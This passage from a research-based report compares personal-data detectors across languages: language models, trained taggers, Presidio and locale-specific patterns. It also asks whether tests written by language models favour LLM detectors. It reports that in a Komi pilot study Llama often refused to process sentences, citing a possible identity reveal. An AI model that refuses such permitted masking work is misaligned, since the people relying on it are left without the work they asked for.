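All these locales have millions of speakers and plenty of text online. In *I Need More Context and an English Translation*, Ilinykh and Szawerna (2025) tested three small language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) on Komi, a language of northern Russia related to Finnish. They translated 170 Komi sentences containing names or places into English and Polish, then ran six prompts on each version, including the original.

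The models did best in English and worst in Komi. Llama's output was often a refusal on the grounds that the task might reveal somebody's identity. Gemma sometimes misidentified Komi as Russian or returned a request for more context. Mistral changed the words. In a Komi sentence about a man who grew up in Paris, its output misspelled "in Paris", left the city unmarked and marked the word for "he" as personal data.

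Word endings caused errors in both Komi and Polish. Gemma correctly labelled both first names in the English sentence "Petya befriends Masha". In Komi, "with Masha" is a single word, *Машакöт*, and Gemma labelled it a surname. In another sentence, it marked the Komi word for "France" without its case ending. A wrong label does no harm in masking, but a misspelled word can leave the item in the text.

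In this pilot study, Ilinykh and Szawerna describe errors but don't calculate accuracy. The models they tested were small and are now old. Current large models would probably refuse less and copy more accurately, but the study shows that an LLM detector can refuse to process a sentence or can rewrite it, which a tagger can't do.

### One detector or one for each locale

On the evidence so far, general language models transfer best across languages. GPT-4.1 protected people about equally well in English, Spanish and Chinese, and Haiku did so in English and Malay. In *REDACT*, the two language models outperformed the other systems in all 25 languages. An organisation that quickly needs acceptable results in a language none of its staff speak should probably start with a general language model. It will pay for every document, wait longer for each answer, and may have to send personal data to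 another company.

RECAP is the strongest argument for adding patterns specific to each locale. A model that handles Portuguese well still missed three quarters of the items in texts from Portugal, and adding patterns more than doubled the share found. Such patterns take little compute to run, and identity, tax and health numbers are the most damaging details to miss. Somebody has to write the patterns and update them when a government changes a format, but this is much less work than building a separate detector, since only nine of the types in Centific's annotation project differed by locale.

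It is less clear whether each language also needs its own tagger. The Meddies-PII tagger covers 17 languages in one small model and beat Privacy Filter in all 12 that Le and colleagues tested, which suggests that training data matters more than having one model per language. A company could therefore run one multilingual tagger everywhere, add patterns and cue words for each country, and use a large model for languages where the tagger does poorly in the company's own tests. None of the studies tested that combination.

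### Do machine-written tests favour language models?

Language models wrote the texts for most of these comparisons, and their plain style may make personal data easier for LLM detectors to find. RAT-Bench also used GPT-4.1 both to mask texts and to attack the masked versions. GPT-4.1 may miss the same clue in both roles, and the benchmark will then count the person as safe. This could inflate GPT-4.1's score but not Presidio's. The Malaysian test uses two different models, but both are versions of Claude.

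Shared blind spots are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. GPT-4.1 identified everyone in the unmasked Chinese texts, so it can recognise the details. To account for the difference between 24% and 86%, it would have to miss well over half of those people only after masking the texts itself. Results on real English text also favour GPT-based tools, which left names in far fewer police reports than Presidio or Privacy Filter did.

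Smaller gaps, such as a ten-point lead on synthetic text, are less certain to hold on real letters and chats. On RECAP's test, for which people wrote the texts but the personal data was invented, GPT-4o on its own found only 44% of the items. On human-labelled text in seven languages, Graehl's trained tagger beat several downloadable language models. These results are reasons for caution, but they don't prove that machine-written tests are biased, because RECAP's scoring was strict and Graehl's tagger had been trained on the entity types in the test.

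A convincing test would need real documents of the same kind, such as discharge letters, from several countries. Native speakers would label them inside the hospitals, and the researchers would bring the detectors to the data, including a version of Presidio with local recognisers and a language model with local instructions. To measure a recall of about 90% to within three percentage points, they would need roughly 385 items of each type in each language:

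$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

That is easy for names and difficult for passport numbers, which few letters contain. A model from a different company should play the attacker.

The researchers could then have a language model write an invented counterpart to each letter, with the same types of detail, and run every detector on both sets. If language models led by 30 points on the invented letters and by 10 on the real ones, about 20 points of their lead would come from the way the test was written.
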